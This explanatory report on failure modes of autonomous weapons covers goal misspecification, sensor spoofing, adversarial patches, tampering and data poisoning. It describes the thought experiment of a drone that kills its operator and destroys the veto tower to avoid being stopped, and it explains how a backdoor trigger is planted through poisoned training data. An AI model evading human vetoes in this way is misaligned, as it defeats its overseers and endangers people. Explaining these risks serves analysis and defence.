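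A program can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In a 2022 experiment with another game, CoinRun, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in training, so the program had no way to learn which one was the goal.

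A weapon could fail in the same ways. If a simulator counts every hit on a tank as a success, a program trained in it may learn to attack wrecked tanks, which are easy to hit and do not shoot back. No publicly documented attack has had this cause. Many current weapons are less exposed to this failure because they use machine learning mainly to recognise objects, while people write the rule for firing.

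The most famous story about a weapon with a badly set goal comes from a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes vetoed a strike, and when its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the vetoes. Within days Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. In 2026 people still repeat the original version as an account of a real test.

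The thought experiment's reasoning about incentives is sound. If each destroyed site earns 10 points and the operator vetoes 30% of strikes, the drone averages 7 points per site with the operator and 10 without. A penalty for killing the operator removes one way of avoiding the veto but leaves the incentive in place, so the drone may still earn more by another method, such as destroying the tower. A better fix would be to award as many points for obeying a veto as for a successful strike. The scenario also makes two large assumptions, that the simulator includes the operator and the tower as things the drone could attack, and that the program tries attacking them often enough to learn that this raises its score. Hamilton said that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, but his argument is about incentives and provides no evidence of how any actual drone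 behaves.

### Weapons that react to one another

A group of weapons can behave badly even if each one works well alone. In a harmless example from 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.998 times the rival's, while the rival's program set its own at 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% every round, and it passed $23 million before anyone noticed.

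Drones that share their detections could form a similar loop. Suppose ten drones inspect a bus, each has a 2% chance of labelling it a troop carrier, and the group attacks only if at least two agree. If their errors are independent, the chance of an attack is about 1.6%. Now suppose the designers program the drones so that when one reports a target, the others look again with a lower detection threshold, which raises their false-positive rate to 20%. The chance of an attack on the bus rises to about 16%. The first drone's mistake helps to produce the second drone's agreement, even though that agreement looks like independent confirmation. Tests of single drones would not reveal the problem.

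Weapons in a group also share faults because they share software. Scharre warns that a failure common to all weapons of one type could make large numbers of them fail at the same time and, in the worst case, attack friendly forces. Human crews would be unlikely to all make the same unusual mistake at once. Similar loops between the weapons of rival forces could cause an escalation that neither side ordered, labelled a "flash war" in UNIDIR's chart.

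No public record describes an attack that began with such an interaction. The evidence that one could comes from other automated systems and from reasoning, and it is strongest for drones that exchange data. The Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia transmitted no radio signal, so they had little opportunity to influence one another.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not expect. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", in Perrow's words as quoted by UNIDIR, so a fault in one part affects the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university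 is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake there can usually wait a few days to be fixed.

UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to belong to larger systems that are. In a complex system, many components depend on the same part, so when something fails it is hard to tell where the trouble started. A clock error in a drone, for example, could disturb its navigation, its tracking and its check on the permitted area at once. The drone is also tightly coupled, because only seconds may pass between a detection and the final dive. UNIDIR cites Chernobyl, the two lost space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as disasters that happened despite careful design, training and backup equipment.

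Scharre reaches the same conclusion and adds that failures in complex systems may be unlikely but are inevitable given enough time. If a weapon has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unintended attack on each mission, the chance of at least one is 63% over 100,000 missions and 95% over 300,000. The same reasoning applies to almost anything that can fail, such as a bus. Perrow makes the more interesting claim that the usual remedies may not reduce the rate much, because each safety device adds a part that can interact with the others. The extra threshold rule in the ten-drone example is a small case of this.

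Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, made the opposing case from the 1980s. They studied organisations that run hazardous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, crews train constantly, several people check the same thing, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing. The US Navy's submarine safety programme is another strong example. The Navy started it after losing the *Thresher* in 1963 and has not lost a submarine certified under it.

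These cases show that complex, tightly coupled systems can run for decades without a disaster, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Perrow's theory. But the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found so many close calls that he sided mostly with Perrow. Given such close calls, a record without disasters may be partly due to luck.

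How far the Berkeley findings apply probably depends on the weapon. A ship's air-defence system has a trained crew that runs it every day and can learn from near misses. A cheap one-way drone has no crew at the scene, and it destroys itself along with most of the evidence. After the reported test near Chasiv Yar, piloted drones were needed to find out what the autonomous ones had hit. An army cannot learn from mistaken attacks it never discovers, even though war gives it far more practice than peacetime exercises and Ukraine's makers revise their drones quickly.

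### How much testing can prove

Suppose a weapon has a probability p of an unintended attack on each test mission. If the missions are independent, the chance of n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can then work out how high p would have to be for a clean run of that length to have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small p:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Testers therefore need about 300 missions without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to show a rate below 1 in 100,000, which would take more than eight years at 100 missions a day. If one mission fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and testers need about 470,000 missions in total to show that same 1 in 100,000 rate.

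A limit of one unintended attack per 100,000 missions is reasonable for an army that flies 1,000 autonomous missions a day. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that army would make an unintended attack every day on average. Testers would need about 3,000 missions without an unintended attack to rule out even that rate.

The bound also holds only for the conditions of the test. No number of flights over Nevada would have revealed the F-22's problem at the 180th meridian. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog, jamming or a low battery, form more than a million combinations. Scharre makes the same point about complex systems in general, which have too many possible interactions to check. A software update can also make earlier results irrelevant. If drones share data, a flight of ten counts as one trial of the group, not ten.

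A computer can run 300,000 simulated missions overnight, but the result bounds the failure rate only in the simulator, which contains only the hazards its designers thought of. Engineers can also prove mathematically, without any trials, that a piece of code meets its specification in every case. Such a proof could rule out the date-line bug in the permitted-area check if the specification described the area correctly, but it could not reveal that the commander forgot to mention the clinic.

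The limits of testing are a reason to narrow a weapon's use more than a reason not to test it. A weapon that attacks only radars at sea for 20 minutes meets far fewer conditions than one that searches for and attacks vehicles around a town all day, so the same number of trials covers a much larger share of them.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum failure rate, but it has a senior official oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

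The rules on method require testers to check hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which would include the loop among the ten drones. After the first operational tests, any change to the system needs further testing to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features and to identify any new operating states (conditions the system can be in). If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, the whole weapon may need testing again. The department must also monitor weapons in service for changes in their surroundings that call for more tests.

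Some design rules address badly set goals. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request an operator's input. Before development starts, reviewers must verify that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for risks to non-targets. Before the weapon is fielded, they must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

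The Pentagon's directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts several kinds from this review, including supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles and drones. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this process works because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

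The 2023 version also requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected, whereas the previous directive required them to "ensure" it (Scharre, 2023). The new wording is weaker but statistically more accurate, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work as expected. However, the directive gives no number, so "sufficient" could mean 300 missions without a failure or 300,000.

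President Trump ordered a further revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but it also demands rigorous testing. It calls for military AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance even outside the intended operating conditions. Taken literally, this definition sets a standard that trials in known conditions cannot show a system meets.

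A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might provoke such incidents so that allies would restrict US use of their bases. He was objecting to what the update might contain, since the memorandum does not order the Pentagon to cut any test.

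The revision was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for a limited update. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the wider change of treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter for software faults because a bug in shared targeting software could misdirect many weapons whose own code is sound.

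### AI-written code and faster reviews

AI now writes much of the world's new software. On 8 September 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, put rules for AI-generated code into effect. The department's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) treats this code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for safety or security. The code must pass the same or similar review as handwritten code, including a search for logical errors and "subtle bugs". Teams must also record which AI models and versions they used.

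These rules address the temptation to adopt AI coding quickly without matching oversight. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, the Pentagon's own guidance, cites research finding that organisations that do this tend to end up with more duplicated code and declining quality. A human reviewer may also struggle to keep up with the volume of code, and the bug in the 200 m school rule would be easy to miss in a long file. The instruction covers AI-written tests as well as AI-written code, which is useful because a model that gets a rule wrong in the code may repeat the error in the test, and the faulty code will then pass.

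The instruction exempts software in research and prototype programmes until it moves into acquisition or operational use. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in a laboratory, but a successful prototype can reach the field quickly in wartime. Reviewers would then have to check a large body of finished code, possibly without a record of which parts AI wrote.

Other new rules speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. Hegseth set them out in a memorandum he signed on 28 September 2026, after a series of drone incursions over US bases. The armed services may no longer repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to a Pentagon release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should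 generally take no more than 10 days. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that if testing points to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while longer-term paperwork continues. The memorandum does not change the rules for using the weapons.

A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, mainly changed who handles the legal reviews. It also instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a Pentagon task force, which gives officials a reason to approve doubtful cases, although delay can also cost lives if drones are attacking a base.

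Many counter-drone weapons are not autonomous, and the directive already exempts supervised defensive ones from senior review, so the ordinary safety review matters more for them. Reusing its results is reasonable if the weapon and its surroundings are the same, since a second identical review would add little. Recognising a material change is harder. A gun that shot down drones safely at a desert base may have the same software and settings at a base beside a civilian airport, where light aircraft and police helicopters fly past every day.

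## How an enemy can deceive a weapon's sensors

An enemy can make a weapon that passed every trial attack the wrong thing by falsifying what its sensors receive. The enemy needs no access to the weapon, since a radio transmitter or a coat of paint may be enough. (Tampering with a weapon's software is a separate problem.) Failure rates from trials are a poor guide to such attacks because they measure how often a weapon is confused by things it meets by chance, while an enemy will look for whatever confuses the weapon most and use it deliberately.

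### How a false signal moves a receiver

Many weapons find their position with GPS or a similar satellite system. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance:

measured distance to a satellite = true distance + c × b

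Here c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The receiver must find four unknowns, its three coordinates and b, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. Light travels 300 m in a millionth of a second, so even tiny timing errors cause large errors in measured distance.

Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position. Spoofing imitates the signals with altered timing, so the receiver calculates the wrong position. Taylor (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, explains that satellite signals are so weak that a stronger false signal can easily overpower them. Ordinary civil GPS signals also contain nothing that proves where they came from.

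Both kinds of interference are common. Taylor describes a recent surge in spoofing attacks on aircraft. WTOP, a Washington radio station, reports that Estonian officials believe Russian interference sent a Ukrainian drone into their airspace in May 2026. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that spoofing has also disrupted US border-protection drones near Mexico.

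### Why a no-strike zone moves too

Suppose a drone is allowed to attack vehicles inside a box drawn on a map around an enemy camp, but not within 200 m of a school. Spoofing makes the drone calculate that it is 500 m east of its real position. Its camera locates vehicles relative to the drone, so their coordinates are also 500 m too far east. The software applies both rules correctly to these wrong coordinates, which in effect moves the box and the 200 m circle around the school 500 m west on the ground.

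A truck parked beside the school now appears to be 500 m away from it. If its false coordinates fall inside the box, the drone may attack. The enemy may have wanted only to protect the camp, in which case neither side intended to endanger the school.

### The University of Texas experiments

In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a University of Texas team took over a flying drone by sending it false GPS signals, a technique called spoofing. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls this the first unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover was possible. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was an unmodified 1.5 m civilian drone of a kind that police forces use. It hovered about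 18 m above the ground, and the transmitter stood on a hilltop 620 m away.

The false signals made the drone's receiver report a movement that was not happening, so the autopilot flew the opposite way to get back to its assigned spot. When the signals indicated a climb, the drone dropped. The deception worked even though the drone measured its height with an altimeter, because its software still used the vertical speed from GPS. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control.

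The team achieved only short-term control of the drone. To steer a drone accurately by spoofing, an attacker must know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will respond. Shepard and colleagues found that making a drone crash is much easier. An enemy is therefore more likely to push a weapon off course than to guide it to a chosen target. Military receivers are harder to deceive than the one in this test because they can use encrypted signals.

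### How a small change can fool a classifier

Ukraine turned to drones with machine vision partly to counter jamming, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. But instead of jamming these drones, an enemy can deceive their image-recognition software.

An enemy can use an adversarial example, an object or image altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Engineers train a network by adjusting its settings to reduce its error, which they measure with a loss function. An attacker instead adjusts the image to increase the error. If x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible without altering any pixel by more than a small amount ε.

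Such changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. A very simple detector might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, add up the results and convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker changes every pixel by 1% of the brightness range in whichever direction lowers the total. The total falls by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5. With the usual conversion, that cuts a score of 0.95 to 0.11. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.05 and barely affecting the score. Real networks are more complicated, but many have a similar weakness.

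An enemy on the ground can change the surfaces a drone's camera films, but not the pixels in its images. Researchers therefore usually confine the changes to a printed patch and allow them to be large and visible. The pattern must still fool the detection software once it is printed, in sunlight, and from different distances and angles. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes a patch that failed when printed. It was designed on a computer and hid a cup from a detector in an edited image, but when it was printed and stuck on the real cup, the detector recognised the cup with full confidence. A patch developed through trials with the real cup did hide it.

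### What physical tests have found

Tests on vehicles have produced very different results. Two studies filmed full-size vehicles from above: *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) and *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Two newer studies used scale models: *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) and *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

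| Test | What the researchers altered | View | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Printed patches on or around three real cars | From about 40 m and 60 m up | Average detection scores fell by 25–80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Patches on a real Jeep or on the ground | Mostly from about 120 m up | No effect in any frame |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Printed decals on two model vehicles | Nearly overhead, equivalent to 21–49 m up | Hid the vehicle in 0 of 21 photographs |
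| Liu and colleagues | Camouflage over a whole 1:18 model car | Various angles and distances | Succeeded 66–73% of the time, depending on the type of detector |

Scale probably explains much of the difference between the first two tests. Du and colleagues designed their patches on footage of the same street and car park where they later used them. One of the patches in the Jeep test was designed on satellite images, where it would have covered a square 48 m across, but the printed version was only 1.2 m across. Hartnett and colleagues also found, in an edited image, that shrinking a patch by about a tenth removed its effect. Their result shows such patches can be fragile, but a better-matched patch might have worked.

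Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal with full knowledge of the detector, but it failed to fool the detector in all 21 tests. That is too few tests to rule out an occasional success. The formula from weapon testing, (1 − p)²¹ = 0.05, gives an upper limit of 13.3% for the success rate, which is above the 12.1% their simulations had predicted. In three more photographs, equivalent to a lower altitude, the detector missed the decorated vehicle once. The researchers warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

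In their simulations, the decal's success also depended on viewing distance and angle. Against software that labels images pixel by pixel, it succeeded 69% of the time from 19–30 m but 4% from 50–63 m. Its success rate was 29% within 10° of directly overhead and zero beyond 60°. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) likewise found in simulation that vehicle camouflage works better from steeper angles, partly because the tyres, which help a detector recognise a vehicle, are out of sight.

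Part of the reported success of such patches has nothing to do with their special patterns. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, between half and nine tenths of the decal's apparent success against object detectors came from having any object of that size on the vehicle. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found something similar in edited images. A random pattern on car roofs cut a detector's mAP from 56.2 to 20.0, and a specially designed one cut it to 6.0. (Their figures for real cars reproduce those of Du and colleagues, so they are not a second confirmation.)

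A disguise can also work better from farther away. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026), a person wearing a specially shaped patch walked towards an infrared camera from 45 m to 15 m. The patch was highly effective beyond 25 m but less effective at closer range, where the detector could pick up more detail. A drone diving on a disguised object might therefore recognise it on the way down, if its software keeps checking.

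### Attacking a model the enemy has never seen

An army's recognition software is normally secret, so an enemy may have to design a pattern against other models and hope that it also fools the army's. Liu and colleagues designed their camouflage against several dissimilar detectors at once. On the model car, it succeeded 65.7% of the time against those detectors, and 72.8% and 70.6% of the time against two other groups of detectors. In simulation, camouflage designed against a single detector did much worse against dissimilar ones.

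*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also found that camouflage worked on detectors it was not designed for, cutting their average precision by at least 47.1% in edited images. When the researchers then projected patterns onto small physical models and photographed them with a smartphone, detection confidence clearly dropped. The attack in *ColorFD* (2026) requires no knowledge of an AI model's inner workings and used patches of plain coloured paper in a controlled physical test.

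A weapon's model may not stay secret. An enemy who recovers an unencrypted model, like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drones, can use it to design patterns to deceive it.

### Hiding a target and drawing fire onto a decoy

Most of these experiments tried to hide a real target, which protects it but does not direct the weapon at anything else. Hiding targets can still raise the risk to civilians indirectly. In the earlier example with 1,000 objects, camouflage that cut the detection rate from 95% to 30% would reduce the military share of flagged objects from 32% to 13%.

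Russia has painted white stripes on military trucks to try to confuse AI-enabled drones. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI Enabled Drones* shows stripes over most of the trucks' surfaces, including the wheels, and compares them to the tyres that Russia laid on aircraft to confuse image-matching missiles. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys explains that the stripes make the trucks look unlike the classifier's training images, which is a deliberate distribution shift, so they don't need to be a calculated adversarial pattern. Nobody has published a measurement of how well the stripes work.

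A decoy causes an unintended attack, because the operators meant to hit a real missile launcher and hit an imitation instead. Usually this only wastes a weapon, but it can kill people near the decoy. Decoys have worked against ordinary missiles, if Ukraine's account is right. The head of Ukraine's air force said in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit mock Patriot batteries and aircraft, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. The Ukrainian steelmaker Metinvest had supplied 250 imitation guns and radars by August 2023.

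Russia uses inflatable aircraft and tanks from China. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports that some of the aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars and that manufacturers advertise models with imitation heat and radio signatures. These are sales claims. The scale of the trade is also unclear. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* cites Russian imports worth at least $121.8 million, but the customs category includes camping and sports equipment.

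### Making a protected object look like a target

The most dangerous deception would make an ambulance or a friendly vehicle look like an enemy one. No publicly documented attack has happened this way, and experiments have only partly demonstrated such deception. In *SABER* (2025), researchers placed a patterned object beside a car, and a driving system detected a second car that did not exist. Hartnett and colleagues got many false detections when they photographed some of their printed patches close up with phones, but the same approach produced none from the air. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports both false alarms and missed targets in altered radar images.

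Making a civilian vehicle look like a target is usually harder than hiding a target. To hide a tank, an enemy has to push its "tank" score below the threshold, but to make an ambulance pass for a tank, the enemy has to push that score above a high threshold and keep it there as the weapon approaches. An enemy could still have a motive to try, since civilian deaths might turn allies against the weapon's user, as Senator Gallego warned.

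Cruder methods may be enough to deceive a weapon's sensors. Berliner Zeitung cites a report that Russian soldiers have mounted dummy machine guns on old vehicles to imitate firing positions. If a civilian later drove one of these vehicles away with the dummy gun still attached, the vehicle could fit the weapon's target profile as well as a real gun truck would.

### Exploiting predictable behaviour

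An enemy who learns a weapon's rules can exploit them. In November 2026 Russian troops were setting up pickups with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. The troops apparently want to draw attacks from Ukrainian drones that recognise targets by camera. UNN notes that there is no reliable data on whether this works. The decoys may also not be a test of full autonomy, since Ukraine officially keeps a human in the loop.

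Because drones with the same software tend to react alike, an enemy can try different decoys, watch which ones attract attacks and reuse the best until the software is updated. The British trader Navinder Sarao used the same tactic in financial markets. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to placing large orders he meant to cancel, which misled other traders and their software about demand.

An enemy can also take advantage of predictable safety rules. If a drone never attacks within 200 m of a school, the enemy can park its launchers that close to one. If the drone holds fire when it is uncertain what it has detected, strange paint may be enough to protect a truck. Removing these rules would put civilians at more risk, so designers may have to accept that the enemy will sometimes exploit them.

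An enemy can also exploit how a weapon is programmed to respond when it loses a signal. After Iran captured a CIA drone in December 2011, an Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed its control link, which made it switch to an autopilot that relied on GPS to fly home, and had then spoofed its position. Shepard and colleagues considered the claim highly questionable because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. But they noted a conjecture that it might have switched to civil signals when jamming blocked the military ones, and so lost the protection of encryption.

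### How well the defences work

Satellite operators can add a digital signature to their signals so that a receiver can check where the data came from. In 2012, proposals to do this for civil GPS lacked funding and were years from use, according to Shepard and colleagues. Europe's Galileo system has offered a free service of this kind since July 2025. The service makes fake navigation messages much easier to reject, but it doesn't prevent jamming, and an enemy may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late.

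Receivers can also check for signs of spoofing, such as unusually strong signals. The 2026 survey of drone security finds machine-learning detectors promising but hard to deploy, because the training data doesn't cover the variety of real attacks, small drones have little computing power, and engineers struggle to validate the detectors in real flight. A drone that detects spoofing also needs another way to navigate or a safe way to end its mission.

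Visual navigation works by matching the ground below with stored images. A false radio signal therefore cannot divert a drone that uses it, or shift a no-strike zone tied to those images. But the images must be current, and the matching can fail in darkness, in fog or over featureless ground.

A weapon is harder to deceive if it uses several types of sensor. Paint that confuses a camera may do nothing to a heat sensor, and RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says that the effect of the stripes depends partly on whether drones combine cameras with heat sensors. But a second sensor helps much less if an enemy can fool both at once, for instance with an inflatable tank that has a heater inside. The infrared experiment also shows that a heat sensor alone can be fooled.

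Engineers can also train a network on altered images labeled correctly, a method called adversarial training. *PBCAT* (2025) applies it to object detectors that face physical patches and patterned clothing. The method helps, but the trained networks still make considerably more errors on altered images than on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one of the best such networks of 2024 misclassified about 6% of ordinary images and about 26% of images with tiny adversarial changes. That test also limited the size of the changes, and an enemy would not have to stay within that limit.

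Training a classifier to recognize one disguise may not protect it against the next. Humphreys told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that a person can easily see through the striped paint, but a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles. He said the Russians could then change the pattern. Recent pictures already show a truck painted in black and white swirls.

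## How an intruder can alter a weapon's software, training data or commands

An enemy who can tamper with a weapon's software, training data or commands can change what the weapon looks for, where it may attack or which orders it accepts. Getting that access is usually much harder than painting stripes on a truck to deceive the weapon, but one change can last for months and affect every weapon that shares the software.

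### What an intruder could change

A small edit to one of an autonomous weapon's stored settings can have a large effect. The table gives hypothetical examples. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio exchange that friendly aircraft and vehicles use to identify themselves.

| Setting | What the intruder does | What the weapon then does |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Raises the maximum length of a "troop carrier" from 8 m to 12 m | Attacks buses as well |
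| No-strike list | Deletes a hospital | Attacks a vehicle parked at the entrance |
| Friend-or-foe status | Replaces the current IFF codes with old ones | Treats friendly aircraft as unidentified |
| Stop command | Changes the key that proves an order is genuine | Rejects its own side's order to stop |

In all four cases the sensors and software would work as designed, but with false settings, so a self-test that checks only for faulty parts would not detect the change. The damage also depends on the weapon's other rules. For example, an air-defence system with the wrong IFF codes endangers friendly aircraft mainly if its rules allow it to fire at unidentified aircraft.

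### The command link

A weapon with a radio link can receive orders in flight, such as a new search area or an instruction to stop. To send false orders, an intruder needs a transmitter within range, knowledge of the message format and, if the link is protected, the secret key. A false order could change the weapon's target directly, whereas spoofed satellite signals only change the position the weapon calculates.

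In 2016 the security researcher Nils Rodday demonstrated such a takeover on a professional drone of a type that police used, which cost about €30,000. The drone's radio chips could encrypt its commands, but the encryption was off, apparently because it slowed the link. Military links are usually better protected, but not always. In 2009 it emerged that militants in Iraq had used a $26 program to record unencrypted video from US Predator drones, though they could not control the aircraft.

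Attackers can also use radio to reach equipment that nobody regards as a command link, such as a radar receiver. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a review of the 2023 financial year by the Pentagon's operational test office, reports that "relatively simple" cyberattacks sent by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. The office had also gathered two years of data on how attacks might affect aircraft identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, and had developed a safe way to reproduce those effects on aircraft flying in exercises. False IFF data could contribute to a weapon firing at the wrong target, although a disrupted mission falls far short of that.

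### Maintenance and updates

A weapon without a radio still receives maps, target profiles and software before launch, usually through a cable, a memory stick or a maintenance laptop. An intruder could alter them by getting into the laptop, the network it connects to or the base where crews load the weapon. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes one weapon that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or "near-siders", people who can physically reach a system without permission to use it, such as visitors touring a warship.

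Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack on equipment with no internet connection. It reached Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, most likely on a memory stick, and changed the speed of the centrifuges until many broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Similar tampering might make a weapon show its crew the correct no-strike list but use a different one in flight.

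Malware has also reached computers that support armed drones. In 2011 the US Air Force found a common password-stealing program on portable drives at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew Predators and Reapers remotely. The Air Force said its pilots kept safe control of the drones throughout.

### The supply chain

An intruder who works for a supplier, or breaks into one, can alter a weapon before the army owns it. Vignard's 2017 UNIDIR paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, warns that any commercial hardware or software in a weapon may contain a deliberate backdoor or an accidental flaw. Autonomous weapons are especially exposed because much of their technology comes from civilian companies. The Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia, for example, ran on a type of computer that anyone can buy.

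Much of the software in such computers is open source, so volunteers may maintain it and anyone can offer changes. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that some logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor had spent more than two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer before adding the backdoor.

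Altered hardware can also stay dormant until it receives a signal. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria, killing at least 12 people, including two children. Israel had hidden explosives in the pagers and sold them to the armed group Hezbollah through front companies. The pagers were not weapons and the tampering was physical, but the attack shows that a state can use a supplier to tamper with thousands of an enemy's devices and activate them together months later.

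Armed forces struggle to check all their suppliers. *GAO Says DOD Should Better Assess Contractors' Cyber Risk* (Setty, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has not done enough to check whether its hundreds of thousands of contractors follow its cybersecurity rules.

### Poisoned training data

An intruder can also alter a weapon's behaviour without changing its code, by tampering with the examples its model learns from. This tampering, known as data poisoning, can leave a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the finished model behave wrongly.

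Suppose an intruder adds pictures of ambulances with an orange square on the roof to a drone's training set and labels them "missile launcher". Training adjusts the network f to reduce its total error, which is now:

total error = Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x′), y′)

The first sum covers the genuine images x and their correct labels y. The second covers the tampered images x′, all of which contain the square, and their false label y′. The network can make both sums small by classifying ordinary vehicles correctly and outputting "missile launcher" whenever it detects the square. It may then pass every trial, because no vehicle in the trials has an orange square. The enemy only has to paint the square on an ambulance's roof to cause an attack on it. The same method could hide tanks if the intruder labels images of tanks with the square as "car".

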